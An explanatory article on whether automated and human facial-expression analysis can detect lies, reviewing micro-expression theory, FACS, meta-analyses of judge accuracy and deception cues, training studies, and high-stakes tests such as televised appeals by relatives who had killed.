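# Can automated facial-expression analysis detect lying, and how reliable is it in interrogation?

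## What does it mean to read lies from a face, and where did the idea come from?

Automated facial-expression analysis uses software to measure the movements of a face on video. In lie detection, one of its proposed uses, a program tracks the brows, eyelids, cheeks and lips of a person answering questions and turns the measurements into a guess about whether the answers are honest. Proposed settings include border checks, staff screening and police interviews. The underlying idea, that a hidden feeling will show on the face whether the speaker likes it or not, is much older than the software.

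A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to mislead. By this definition, a witness who misremembers the colour of a car is not lying, but a man who tries to deceive and accidentally tells the truth is. Whether a statement is a lie therefore depends on the speaker's belief and intention, which a camera does not record.

### Movement, emotion and deception

A camera records facial movement, and concluding from that movement that someone is lying takes two inferences. The first is from movement to emotion, for example that a speaker whose lip corners went up is pleased. The second is from emotion to deception, for example that a speaker who is pleased while professing grief is faking the grief. Either inference can be wrong even if the other is right.

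*Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication*, a review by Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli (2023), describes an experiment in which volunteers entered a laboratory through a bare corridor, did some tasks and left by the same door. During the tasks, the experimenters replaced the corridor with a small, bright green room containing a red office chair. Almost all the volunteers reported being surprised and believed their faces had shown it, but only 5% made the textbook surprise face. The review also cites a meta-analysis, a pooled analysis of many studies, that found a modest to low match between people's coded expressions and the emotions they reported.

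Patterson and colleagues are not neutral here, because one of them, Fridlund, developed a rival theory that expressions are tools for influencing other people, not readouts of feeling. But the psychologist they criticise most, Paul Ekman of the University of California, San Francisco, also considered whether an emotion can occur without an expression, and an expression without an emotion, in *Facial Expression and Emotion* (1993). The dispute is over how often this happens.

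The second inference depends on lying feeling different from telling the truth. A chapter from the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, describes this as the key assumption behind the hope of detecting lies. It assumes that knowingly lying puts a person in a different psychological state from being honest, and that this state affects speech and behaviour. Sometimes it surely does. But as Patterson and colleagues point out, a truthful suspect may be afraid of not being believed, angry at the suspicion, or rattled at being put on the spot. A liar may feel very little. Even correctly recognising fear doesn't reveal its cause. Patterson and colleagues give the example of a friend who scowls when someone asks her about the weather. The weather may be bad, the question may have annoyed her, or she may still be upset about yesterday's argument.

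A program can in principle learn from recordings which facial movements went with lies, without identifying an emotion first. This removes one source of error, but the program still needs some movement that accompanies lying regularly enough to be useful. The usual reason for expecting such a movement is the theory of hidden emotion.

### Expressions that escape control

The theory that lies show in the face has roots in the nineteenth century. In *The Expression of the Emotions in Man and Animals* (1872), Charles Darwin argued that people can partly repress the actions that habitually accompany a state of mind, but that the muscles "least under the separate control of the will" are the most likely to act anyway. He did not clearly identify those movements. Sigmund Freud made a similar claim in 1905, writing that if a person keeps his lips silent, "betrayal oozes out of him at every pore",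 though he was mostly interested in slips of the tongue and dreams.

Haggard and Isaacs (1966), in *Micromomentary facial expressions as indicators of ego mechanisms in psychotherapy*, ran films of therapy sessions at about one-sixth of normal speed and saw expressions that nobody had noticed at full speed. They interpreted these as signs of content that the patient was suppressing. Later writers shortened "micromomentary expression" to "micro-expression", meaning a facial expression that lasts under half a second and supposedly reveals a concealed emotion. The time limits vary by author. Patterson and colleagues give a range of 1/25 to 1/5 of a second for the micro-expressions Ekman's group had in mind. The shortest of those would fill a single frame of video shot at 25 frames a second.

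Ekman and his colleague Wallace Friesen supplied the theory in *Nonverbal Leakage and Clues to Deception* (1969), where they distinguished two ways a deceiver can slip up. A deception clue suggests to the other person that something is wrong but doesn't reveal what, as when someone hiding anger suddenly moves stiffly. Leakage reveals the concealed information itself, as when anger flashes across that person's face.

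Ekman and Friesen argued that leakage happens because a deceiver can hold back or fake signals only with the parts of his body that he monitors. People monitor the parts that others watch and comment on. Others watch the face most closely, because it moves fast, can form many distinguishable patterns and is hard to hide. They watch the hands less and barely look at the feet. People therefore get a lifetime of practice in controlling their faces and almost none in controlling their feet, so the feet should give more away. But the face is so quick that an expression may begin before the person notices and suppresses it, which produces a micro-expression. Ekman and Friesen concluded that the face is "equipped to lie the most and leak the most". They wrote that it was the most confusing source of information during deception and, apart from micro-expressions, not a major source of clues.

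Ekman and Friesen's paper is an odd founding document for facial lie detection, since it ranks the face last as a source of clues to deception. Besides micro-expressions, it lists some cruder facial clues: a smile that lasts too long, a frown that is too severe, and a look of fear with too little surprise mixed in. Ekman and Friesen also thought that some people hardly leak such clues at all, such as actors, courtroom lawyers, diplomats and successful used-car salesmen. They expected leakage to decrease as people read about it and began to watch themselves.

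The evidence in the 1969 paper was thin, and its authors said so. They had films of 120 short interviews with 40 women in a psychiatric hospital, but they could be sure in only three interviews that deception had occurred and what it concealed. They showed those three films without sound to observers, who saw either the head or the body and ticked words that described the patient. The clearest result came from a woman recovering from acute schizophrenia who, by the researchers' account, was denying her illness to herself as well as to others. Of the 27 people who saw her head, 81% ticked "friendly" and 18% "tense". Of the 28 who saw her body, 25% ticked "friendly" and 68% "tense".

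Only one interview involved deliberate deception of another person, by a depressed patient who was pretending to be well. There the pattern held only partly, since 89% of those who saw her face ticked "anxious". Ekman and Friesen attributed this to the end of the film, where she gave up the pretence and cried. They acknowledged that none of this tested the theory directly. Nobody had compared micro-expressions with ordinary ones or could be certain what the patients were withholding. In later terms, they lacked ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of whether a statement was a lie.

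A better-controlled experiment with nursing students followed in the 1970s. In the honest condition, the students watched a pleasant film and described their feelings truthfully to an interviewer. In the deceptive condition, they watched amputations and severe burns and had to hide their distress while the interviewer asked questions like "Are you telling me the truth?" Untrained observers who saw the students' faces could not tell the two conditions apart. The researchers argued that the telltale expressions had been too brief for untrained eyes, and reported that four experienced facial analysts judged most of the recordings correctly. According to Patterson and colleagues, the report gave no procedure, criteria or detailed results for those four analysts, and did not make clear whether they knew which condition they were judging. Micro-expressions were thus introduced into lie detection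 to explain why the untrained observers had failed, and independent researchers did not examine until years later whether such expressions accompany lies.

The nursing students and the patients were also all hiding a feeling, whereas a suspect who denies having been at a certain address is hiding a fact. The theory applies to the suspect only if the denial itself causes an emotion, such as fear of discovery or guilt, and that emotion then leaks.

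### A notation for the face

Researchers needed a way to record what a face did without first deciding what it meant. In 1978, Ekman and Friesen published the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which describes any facial expression as a set of numbered muscle movements called action units (AUs). In the Association for Psychological Science's *Paul Ekman*, a collection of tributes from 2026, the psychologist Robert Levenson recalls that the pair had used electrical stimulation to map how the face changes when a particular muscle contracts. Another contributor, Erika Rosenberg, remembers that they avoided even the word "smile".

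AU1, for example, raises the inner ends of the eyebrows, while AU4 lowers the brows and draws them together. AU6 raises the cheeks and bunches the skin around the eyes, and AU12 raises the corners of the lips. A coder going through a video frame by frame would write AU6 + AU12 for what most people would call a warm smile and AU12 alone for a smile that involves only the mouth.

FACS has no code for "happy" or "lying"; people add those interpretations afterwards. Even the interpretation of a smile can be disputed. The neuroscientist Richard Davidson, in the same collection, reports that he and Ekman found that only smiles involving the muscle around the eye went with a pattern of brain activity he had previously linked to positive feeling. Patterson and colleagues reply that people easily produce such smiles on request and often show them in highly scripted social encounters. Both sides could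 agree on every action unit in a recording and still disagree about whether the smile was sincere.

FACS gave researchers a way to look for small facial differences between lying and truth-telling. But almost twenty years after the leakage paper, Ekman and colleagues (1988) noted that no one had yet tried to identify these subtle clues. Earlier experiments had lumped all smiles and laughter together, and most had found no difference.

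In his essay *Why Don't We Catch Liars?*, Ekman granted that most people who try to catch liars do no better than chance, or only slightly better. He thought this was partly because the lies they judged had too little at stake. Only when a lie matters, he argued, will the liar feel enough fear, guilt or "duping delight" (the thrill of getting away with it) to give himself away. Strong emotion also disrupts his thinking, so his story comes out evasive or implausible. This is a reasonable point, since a student who lies for an experimenter does not risk prison. But it also makes the theory hard to refute, because a defender can attribute any failure in the laboratory to low stakes, and in real cases, where the stakes are high, researchers often can't be sure who was lying.

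The idea still spread widely. Ekman's book *Telling Lies* came out in 1985, and the American Civil Liberties Union has posted a copy of the 1992 edition with page stamps from the US Transportation Security Administration, which runs airport security. In 2006, that agency began training officers to watch passengers for behavioural signs. Law enforcement and national security organisations have used his research on deception, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Emotional Profiling*, and he was the model for the hero of the television series *Lie to Me*. He died on November 17, 2025, aged 91, according to the Paul Ekman Group's *The Passing of Dr. Paul Ekman* (2025). The Society for Affective Science's *Remembering Dr. Paul Ekman* said he had arguably launched its field and called his theorizing "rich and complex as well as controversial".

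### Counting the errors

Testing the idea means counting right and wrong verdicts, and the counts are easy to misread. Suppose a detector, human or machine, judges 100 statements, half of them lies, and the experimenter knows which are which.

| | Marked as a lie | Marked as true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 27 (correct) | 23 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Truthful statements | 23 (false positives) | 27 (correct) | 50 |
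| All statements | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts, which in this table is 27 + 27 out of 100, or 54%. A false positive is a truthful statement judged deceptive, and a false negative is a lie judged truthful. The base rate is the share of statements that are lies, here 50%. Chance level is the accuracy of guessing, which is 50% when lies and truths are equally common, however one guesses. The majority-class score is the accuracy of always giving the more common answer, and it is also 50% here because lies and truths are equally common.

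These figures diverge when the mix of lies and truths changes. If 20 of 100 statements are lies and the same detector is right 54% of the time on both lies and truths, its accuracy is still 54%. Tossing a coin still averages 50%, but guessing "lie" at random 20 times in 100 now averages 68%. Answering "true" every time scores 80% without looking at any faces, though it never catches a liar. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the base rate of lies.

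Patterson and colleagues quote the 54% figure from a 2013 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. It is the accuracy of human observers who judge deception from behaviour. Over thousands of verdicts, an edge of four points is enough to show that people do slightly better than chance, but it helps very little in a single case. If an investigator has no other evidence, and thinks a suspect is as likely to be lying as not, a detector that marks the denial as a lie raises the probability of a lie only from 50% to 54%, because 27 of the 50 marked statements in the table are lies. An investigator who acts on such marks will wrong a truthful person 46 times in every 100. Running the same detector again may not help, because a suspect with a naturally anxious face will look anxious the second time too. Where fewer than half of people are lying,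 as among airline passengers, a marked statement is even less likely to be a lie.

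## How well do people detect lies?

Most of what researchers know about human lie detection comes from experiments in which they record people lying or telling the truth, then ask strangers to identify the lies. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) pooled 206 reports of such experiments, about a third of them unpublished, with 24,483 judges and 4,435 speakers. In a typical experiment, 41 judges each assessed 16 statements lasting just under a minute. The judges had no special training or polygraph and had to decide immediately.

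People asked to sort statements into lies and truths were right 54% of the time on average, and this result is stable across groups. Of the 292 groups of judges, more than three quarters averaged above 50%, but fewer than one in seven averaged above 60%. The best group averaged 73% and the worst 31%. Results varied most where there were few judgments, as would be expected from chance.

Bond and DePaulo considered people's advantage over guessing nontrivial. Relative to how much judges' scores vary, it is larger than about 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. But the scores vary little, so even a modest advantage looks large by this measure.

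### Why people recognise truths more often than lies

The 54% average combines different accuracy rates for truths and lies. Where Bond and DePaulo could separate the two, judges correctly classified 61.3% of the truthful statements but only 47.6% of the lies. The cause is truth bias, the tendency to judge statements as true more often than they are. Judges called 56.9% of the statements true, although only about half were.

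A judge who ignored the speakers and answered "true" at random 56.9% of the time would be right about 56.9% of the truths and 43.1% of the lies, an average of 50%. The real judges did about 4.5 points better on both. Their ability to tell lies from truths therefore accounts for only those 4.5 points, and their bias toward answering "true" accounts for the whole gap of almost 14 points between their accuracy on truths and on lies.

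The same judges would therefore score differently if the proportion of lies changed. Bond and DePaulo estimated that they would be right about 60% of the time where almost nobody lied and about 48% where almost everybody did. The experiments mostly avoid this problem by using equal numbers of lies and truths, but few real settings have that mix. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis, focusing on truth bias and the implications of the 50–50 mix.

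Being more suspicious doesn't make people more accurate. Groups that caught more lies also tended to misjudge more truths, and the share of statements a group called true had almost no relation to its overall accuracy. False accusations were common even with the truth bias. Given 100 lies and 100 truths, the average judge would call about 48 of the lies and 39 of the truths deceptive, so almost half of the accusations would be wrong.

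Psychologists disagree about what causes the bias toward believing statements. Bond and DePaulo suggested that people imagine a liar as anxious and ashamed, and most liars don't look like that. People also dislike accusing someone they are talking to of lying. Judges who were in conversation with the speaker called 65% of statements true. Belief may also be a quick first reaction that people correct if they have time to think. The experiments in *The Source of the Truth Bias* counted against this, since the decline in the bias was unrelated to the time available. A further experiment instead supported the idea that judges believe statements that seem internally consistent.

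*Veracity judgement, not accuracy* (Zloteanu, Bull and colleagues, 2020) describes a theory that the bias depends on experience, so people assume honesty where lying is rare and dishonesty where they expect lies, as in a police interview. An interviewer may therefore have the opposite bias from the average student in a laboratory.

### What the face contributes

Bond and DePaulo also compared judges' accuracy with different kinds of recording, which is the comparison most relevant to facial analysis. Judges were right 50.5% of the time with silent video, 53.0% with sound alone, and 54.0% with both. In experiments that compared these formats directly, judges also did worse with silent video. People did better even with a written transcript than with silent video.

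Some of the silent videos showed only the speaker's face. Across 15 such samples, judges distinguished lies from truths by 0.01 of a standard deviation, which is effectively nothing. People's limited skill at detecting lies seems to come almost entirely from the words and the voice. The result for faces agrees with Ekman and Friesen's 1969 view that people control their faces well, although judges who saw only the body did no better. The face may still contain information, because a camera might pick up movements that observers miss.

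People detect lies somewhat better when they know how the speaker normally behaves. In experiments, judges who had already seen the speaker were right 55.9% of the time, compared with 52.3% for those who had not. This is the best evidence here for using a personal baseline, meaning how someone's face normally moves when they tell the truth, though the judges may not have relied on faces alone.

Outside the laboratory, people usually have more information to judge by. Bond and DePaulo cite research in which people described how they had discovered a lie. They rarely mentioned how the liar had behaved while telling it. More often they had found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or other people.

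### Police officers and "wizards"

Experts seem to be no better than other people at detecting lies. Bond and DePaulo's data included 2,842 people whose work gave them some claim to expertise, among them detectives, judges, customs officials, psychiatrists and polygraph examiners. In 20 comparisons where experts and non-experts judged the same statements, the experts did worse by 0.025 of a standard deviation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across the whole literature, experts scored 54.5% and non-experts 53.3%, but most of that advantage disappeared once Bond and DePaulo adjusted for differences between the studies. The experts seemed more sceptical, calling 52% of statements true, compared with 56% for non-experts.

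Professional experience may improve lie detection less than it appears to. Bond and DePaulo list a lack of feedback on errors among Ekman's explanations for poor lie detection. A customs officer who believes a smuggler's lie, for example, seldom learns of the mistake. Zloteanu and colleagues add that people are overconfident in their ability to detect lies, so a detective who feels sure that a suspect is lying probably overestimates the chance of being right.

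Individual judges also differ less in ability than their scores suggest. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, cite a second meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo (2008) as showing that people barely differ in the ability to detect deceit. Some speakers seem honest, and others dishonest, whatever they say. Zloteanu and colleagues mention a theory that average accuracy is slightly above chance because of a few "transparent" liars whom almost anyone can catch.

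Ekman and his colleague Maureen O'Sullivan claimed to have found exceptions. From about 20,000 people, including police officers, lawyers, psychologists, students and Secret Service agents, they identified 50 "truth wizards" who were at least 80% accurate. The wizards reportedly combined many cues, including micro-expressions and inconsistencies between emotion, body language and speech.

In 2007, Charles Bond and Ahmet Uysal objected that these scores might be due to chance. If everyone who takes a ten-statement test has a true accuracy of 54%, about 9 people in 100 will still get eight or more right, or nearly 1,800 out of 20,000. If the researchers require the same score on a second test, about 160 people will remain, and after a third about 14. So whether finding 50 wizards is impressive depends on how many tests they took, how long the tests were and how the researchers scored them.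 Critics complained that Ekman and O'Sullivan had not fully published their methods and results.

O'Sullivan replied that Bond and Uysal had attacked a chapter describing the early stages of a research programme. A later experiment gives her some support. Gary Bond, a psychologist at Winston-Salem State University, tested 112 law enforcement officers and 122 students under a stricter protocol and found two people, both correctional officers, who were exceptionally fast and accurate. A few unusually good judges may therefore exist, but they are at most a tiny share of the population, and an agency that wanted to hire them would have to test many people repeatedly to separate skill from luck.

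Ekman's argument about low stakes can also be checked against the data. Bond and DePaulo found 20 studies that varied how much the speakers wanted to be believed. Lies were slightly easier to detect (by 0.17 of a standard deviation) when the speakers were motivated. But across the wider literature, accuracy was 53.9% for motivated speakers and 53.4% for the rest, a difference that could easily be chance.

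Motivation had a clearer effect on how honest people looked. Judges watching silent video believed unmotivated speakers 54% of the time and motivated speakers only 47%. Bond and DePaulo proposed that people who fear being disbelieved look like the popular image of a liar, whether or not they are lying. If they are right, raising the stakes makes honest people look less honest too, which is a problem for any method that relies on visible nervousness.

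The comparison of experts with non-experts averaged over many kinds of lie, so experienced detectives could still be good at judging a murder suspect's denials. Bond and DePaulo answered that researchers had by then also studied murderers' lies and criminal interrogations, and that accuracy for high-stakes lies had stayed within a few points of 50%.

### Does micro-expression training help?

If people miss lies because micro-expressions pass too quickly, learning to see these expressions should help them detect lies. Ekman developed the Micro Expression Training Tool (METT) to teach this skill. Its opening test shows a photograph of an emotional expression for a tenth of a second between two neutral pictures of the same person, and the user then chooses one of seven emotions, such as fear or contempt. Someone who does well on this test can read posed expressions quickly, but may still be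 unable to tell whether a frightened speaker is lying.

In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool* (2019), Sarah Jordan and colleagues examined whether training with the Micro-Expressions Training Tool (METT) helps people detect lies. One group of participants trained with METT, another received bogus training and a third received none, and all of them then tried to tell truths from lies. The bogus training was a control, since any training might make people more attentive or more suspicious. The METT group did no better than the other two, and guessing would have been slightly more accurate.

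Marginal Revolution's *Lie to Me* (2019) quotes Jordan and colleagues' conclusion that their findings "do not support the use of METT as a lie detection tool". They noted that training in micro-expressions made up a large part of US airport screening, and said they knew of no earlier research on whether METT improved lie detection or screening. They ran only one experiment, and the exact content of the government's course was classified. Still, the people promoting the training should have run a test like this before it was used at airports.

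Zloteanu and colleagues found a similar result using a different method. They gave 41 people METT's opening test and a test of fainter, partial expressions, then asked them to judge recorded lies and truths. Skill at recognising expressions was unrelated to accuracy, and more empathic people were less accurate. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a weak relationship. In a further experiment, real emotion-recognition training made no difference to people's judgments compared with bogus training or no training, whether or not the lies concerned emotions.

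Some evidence also supports training. Matsumoto et al. (2012) taught people a mixture of verbal and nonverbal signs, and they became more accurate at judging both truths and lies in videos about mock crimes, but not in videos about opinions. Since the course covered the analysis of statements as well as faces, micro-expressions may not have contributed to the improvement. The paper is also available from Humintell, which sells such training, and this is a reason to want independent replication.

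### Wrong cues or weak cues?

People may do so badly because they look for the wrong signs, or because there is little to see. Surveys seem to support the first explanation. In 51 of 58 countries, the sign of lying that people mentioned most often was avoiding eye contact, which is not a valid indicator. But Hartwig and Bond suspected that people don't really judge others by the signs they list in surveys.

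Hartwig and Bond collected studies that had measured both how speakers behaved and how honest they seemed to judges. Avoiding eye contact had only a modest influence on judgments. People were much more likely to suspect speakers who seemed incompetent or ambivalent, or whose stories sounded implausible. Hartwig and Bond then compared how strongly each of 57 cues was linked to judgments of lying and to actual lying. The two sets of links correlated at 0.59, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In studies that had measured both sets on the same speakers, the correlation was 0.72. People were therefore using broadly the right cues, but those cues were linked much more weakly to lying than to being thought a liar.

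To find out what limits accuracy, Hartwig and Bond used the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised to study judgments from uncertain signs. Here accuracy means the correlation between actual lying and judgments of lying, and the model expresses it as a product:

accuracy = predictability of lying × predictability of judgments × matching

Predictability of lying is how well a statistical formula can predict lies from the speakers' measured behaviour. Predictability of judgments is how well a similar formula can predict the judges' verdicts from the same behaviour, and it falls when judges are inconsistent. Matching is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, which is high when people weigh the cues roughly as they should. The estimates were:

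0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The smallest factor is 0.36, the predictability of lying. Changing the factors shows how much each one matters.

| Change | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.21 |
| Judges weigh the cues perfectly | 0.23 |
| Judges apply their present weights with perfect consistency | 0.33 |
| Judges do both | 0.36 |
| Lying becomes as predictable as the things people judge in other lens-model studies (0.80) | 0.47 |

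Stronger cues would thus improve accuracy a great deal, but teaching people the right cues would improve it very little. One weakness is that Hartwig and Bond inferred the matching figure instead of measuring it. They divided the known accuracy by the other two factors, which assumes that the errors of the two formulas are unrelated. Using the small correlations between such errors in other research, they calculated that matching could be between 0.73 and 0.86. Even then, perfect weighting would raise accuracy only to between 0.24 and 0.27, so their conclusion still holds.

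Whether a program could do much better than people depends on which explanation is right. If people failed because they watched for the wrong signs, a program that had learned the right ones could easily beat them. But if the signs themselves are weak, they limit the program too. It can still gain something from consistency, since it doesn't get tired and can treat a raised eyebrow the same way every time. In the lens model, however, perfect consistency and perfect weighting together lead only to 0.36, and that figure comes from studies of words and voices as well as faces.

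In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) had four language models, none of them among the year's strongest, make 39,200 judgments of whether 700 written statements were true. For half of the judgments, the models could consult academic works on one of seven theories of deception. They were right 54.5% of the time with these works and 54.6% without them, almost exactly the human average. The choice of theory made little difference to accuracy, but it greatly changed how readily the models believed the statements. They called 32% of statements true with one theory and 88% with another. The experiment used only text, so it did not test facial analysis.

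The 0.36 is an average over 59 samples, the middle half of which ranged from 0.24 to 0.65, so it is not a fixed limit for future systems. A camera can also record faster and smaller movements than researchers usually measured in those studies. But more measurements alone are not enough. The studies used between 2 and 38 cues, and those with more cues did not predict lying any better. To do much better than people, a facial system would have to find movements that both observers and researchers have overlooked and that are more closely connected with lying than the known cues.

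## Does lying change the face in a consistent way?

The most influential survey of the signs of lying is a meta-analysis that Bella DePaulo and colleagues published in 2003. They pooled 116 studies in which researchers had measured how people behave when lying and when telling the truth. The results covered 158 possible cues, about two thirds of them nonverbal. To make the studies comparable, DePaulo and colleagues converted each difference into an effect size called d:

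d = (average for lies − average for truths) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people differ from one another. Suppose truthful people smile an average of 10 times in an interview, with a standard deviation of 5, and liars smile an average of 11 times. Then d is 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2. A d of zero means lying makes no difference on average, and a negative d means liars show the behaviour less.

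| Cue | d | Accuracy from this cue alone |
|---|---|---|
| Dilated pupils | 0.39 | 58% |
| Raised chin | 0.25 | 55% |
| Pressed lips | 0.16 | 53% |
| Pleasant face | −0.12 | 52% |
| Blinking | 0.07 | 51% |
| Eye contact | 0.01 | 50% |
| Smiling, all kinds together | 0.00 | 50% |

The last column is calculated from d, assuming that half the people are lying, that the measurements follow a normal distribution, and that the investigator sets the cutoff midway between the averages for liars and truth-tellers.

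For a cue with an effect size of d = 0.2, the scores of liars and truth-tellers overlap by 92%. About 58% of liars score above the average truth-teller, compared with 50% of truth-tellers. The best possible cut-off classifies people correctly 54% of the time, which is also the average for human judges. Most cues are weaker. Among the better-studied ones, the median absolute d was about 0.10.

The strongest cue in the table, pupil size, isn't a muscle movement that FACS describes, and it also changes with light. Liars may smile differently despite the zero for smiles in the table, because most researchers counted every smile alike, as Ekman had complained. The very few who separated smiles of enjoyment from put-on smiles found that liars showed fewer smiles of enjoyment and more put-on ones, but they studied only small groups.

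### Could the true effects be larger, or smaller?

DePaulo and colleagues examined each cue separately, and defenders of behavioural cues reasonably object that a trained observer would look for several at once. If an investigator combines unrelated cues that each have d = 0.2, the combined d is 0.2 multiplied by the square root of the number of cues. Four such cues give a d of 0.4 and an accuracy of 58%, and 25 give a d of 1.0 and an accuracy of 69%. But facial cues are rarely unrelated, since a person who presses the lips together often pushes up the chin as well. The investigator also has to know in advance which cues to count and how much weight to give each.

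Defenders also argue that cues get stronger as the stakes rise. DePaulo and colleagues found this for some cues. The effect for voice pitch, which is not a facial cue, was 0.59 when speakers had a reason to succeed and roughly zero when they had none. The 0.59 effect is much larger than any in the table.

In 2019, the psychologist Timothy Luke used simulations to argue that small studies and selective publication may have greatly inflated the published effects. For example, if many experiments each compared 20 liars with 20 truth-tellers on a cue whose true d is 0.2, the measured d would vary a lot by chance, and only values above about 0.64 would be statistically significant. About one experiment in ten would reach that threshold. If journals mainly published those, readers would mostly see effects at least three times the true size.

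Luke concluded that nobody could tell from the existing literature whether a given cue was real. Some of the effects may be real, but the larger values in the table each rest on a handful of samples, which makes them the most vulnerable to distortion.

An average near zero could also hide real differences between individuals. If half of all people smile more when they lie and the other half smile less by the same amount, d for smiling will be zero, even though each person has a reliable sign. *An Honest Joker reveals stereotypical beliefs about the face of deception* (Zhou, Jenkins and Zhu, 2023) cites earlier work hinting at such differences, in which extroverts tended to move less when lying and introverts tended to move more. Using such signs would require recordings of the same person lying and telling the truth under similar pressure, which police seldom have.

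### How often do micro-expressions occur?

A survey like DePaulo's might miss micro-expressions because they are brief and possibly rare. The nursing-student experiment of the 1970s did not establish whether they accompany lies at all.

In 2008, Stephen Porter and Leanne ten Brinke looked for micro-expressions in people who were shown emotional pictures and had to respond with a genuine expression, a false one or a blank face. They went through the video frame by frame. Of 697 expressions, only 14 contained a micro-expression, and six of those 14 were in genuine displays. Ekman and Friesen's description required a micro-expression to involve the whole face, but none of the 14 did. Micro-expressions were therefore too rare to be of much use, and those that appeared were hardly better than chance as evidence of concealment.

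The same line of research gave more support to leakage, Darwin's idea that some muscles escape voluntary control, than to micro-expressions. In *Cry Me a River* (2012), ten Brinke and Porter report that nobody in the laboratory seemed able to fake emotions without sometimes betraying the real one, most often when the faked emotion was negative. The betrayals were usually subtle and confined to the upper or lower face, such as a smirk from someone trying to look sad. In a later experiment, betrayals were more likely and lasted longer when people masked an intense emotion.

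But the participants were hiding an emotion that a picture had just caused. Those who covered it with another emotion blinked more, while those who tried to show nothing blinked less. An observer who doesn't know which of these a liar is trying to do can't know whether to look for more blinking or less.

The most favourable result for brief expressions comes from David Matsumoto and Hyisung Hwang's 2018 study of lies about a future malicious act. *Catching a Liar Through Facial Expression of Fear* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2021) reports that expressions of negative emotion lasting less than 0.4 or 0.5 seconds distinguished liars from truth-tellers in that study. In 2020, Matsumoto and Hwang reported that clusters of nonverbal behaviour also distinguished the two groups in checkpoint screening interviews.

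These results deserve weight because the lies were about intentions rather than pictures. However, the time limits are at least twice the fifth of a second that Ekman's group allowed, so they include many expressions that an attentive person could see unaided. Matsumoto also founded the training company Humintell, so independent replication matters here too.

Other researchers have found different expressions. In *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* (2018), communication researcher Judee Burgoon describes a study that used a concealed information test, in which an examiner presents details that only a guilty person should recognise. Guilty participants showed less contempt and more intense smiles than innocent ones, the opposite of what the leakage theory would predict. Burgoon also notes that liars often put on an appeasing smile, which observers can mistake for pleasure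 or comfort.

### People who pleaded for relatives they had killed

People who lie in laboratory studies have little at stake, so ten Brinke and Porter collected television footage of 78 people appealing for the return of a missing relative or for information about the relative's killer. The footage came from Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. Thirty-five of the people making appeals had been involved in the killing.

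The evidence of who was lying was stronger than in most research on real crimes. Courts had convicted all 35 deceptive pleaders, on evidence such as the victim's blood, security footage, phone records, or a confession that the killer never withdrew. In 34 of the 43 genuine cases, courts had convicted someone else on similarly strong evidence. In the other nine, the relative had died by suicide, had been found alive with an abductor, or had been found with no foul play involved. Coders who did not know which pleas were honest classified the emotion in each of 74,731 frames, rating the upper and lower face separately.

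The deceptive pleaders failed to produce convincing sadness and unintentionally showed signs of happiness. They also used fewer words and more tentative ones, such as "maybe". Burgoon summarises a related analysis of individual facial muscles, in which genuine pleaders more often contracted the muscles that draw the brows together (AU4) and pull the lip corners down (AU15). Deceptive pleaders more often raised the whole forehead, apparently in a failed attempt to look sad, and slightly contracted the muscle that lifts the lip corners (AU12).

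Four signs together (a raised eyebrow, a smile, fewer words and more tentative language) separated the honest pleas from the deceptive ones with about 90% accuracy. Two of the signs were verbal, so the figure doesn't measure how well the face alone distinguishes them. The findings looked like high-stakes confirmation of Ekman's theory. The university's announcement, UBC Okanagan News' *Emotional pleas focus of extensive psychology study* (2011), described them as "solid guidelines" for telling whether a plea was genuine and mentioned the hope that they would help the police.

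The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to lying. Twenty of the deceptive pleaders were appealing for a spouse or partner, compared with only one of the genuine pleaders, most of whom were parents or children of the missing person. The liars were mostly men, while the genuine pleaders were about evenly split. A person who ignored the footage and answered "lying" for every spouse or partner and "truthful" for everyone else would have been right in 62 of the 78 cases, or 79%. The relationship was not one of the behavioural signs, but a husband may grieve in public differently from the mother of a missing child, so some of the supposed signs of lying might instead reflect being a husband. A feature that predicts the answer in one set of recordings but has nothing to do with lying is called a shortcut.

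The researchers had also found their signs in the same recordings that produced the 90% figure. Choosing the signs that work in a small sample, then scoring them on that sample, overstates their accuracy. The proper check is to fix the signs and then test them on new cases.

Ten Brinke did this herself, with Sprigings and colleagues, in *Behavioral detection of emotional, high-stakes deception* (2025). It is a registered report, meaning reviewers approved the method before anyone knew the results. Only some of the cues appeared again in the new appeals. Together, the cues distinguished lies from truth no better than chance, according to UBC Okanagan News' *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think* (2025). In that article, ten Brinke warned against relying on signals "that work in one group", especially in police interviews, and suggested that a more personalised approach might be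 needed.

Few results in this field are such direct evidence against facial cues. The stakes were very high, the researcher had good reason to want her original finding to hold, and the signs came from the theory she was testing. Some facial cue may still work for appeals like these, since a few did recur, but the failure removes the best-known case in which a set of such cues had seemed accurate enough to use.

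### Fear on a game show

Shen and colleagues compared each person's lies with the same person's truths to try to rule out differences between people. They used 16 contestants from *The Moment of Truth*, an American game show with a top prize of $500,000. Before the show, each contestant answered 50 questions while connected to a polygraph. The host then repeated 21 of them in front of an audience, and the questions became increasingly personal. Contestants lost the game if they gave an answer that was a lie according to the polygraph.

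The researchers expected liars to fear discovery and try to suppress the fear, but still show it in short bursts. They ran the footage through OpenFace, a free program that estimates the strength of action units in each frame, and looked at seven units associated with fear. The clearest difference was in AU20, which stretches the lips sideways. On a scale from 0 to 5, it averaged 0.08 when contestants lied and 0.14 when they told the truth. Five of the other six units also averaged lower during lies, but none of those differences met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance.

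The liars therefore showed less fear than the truth-tellers. Shen and colleagues took this as support for the leakage theory, because people who try harder to repress fear should show it for a shorter time. AU20 lasted about 0.5 seconds on average during lies and 0.7 seconds during truths. But if both more fear and less fear can count as leaked fear, the theory is little help to an investigator deciding what to look for.

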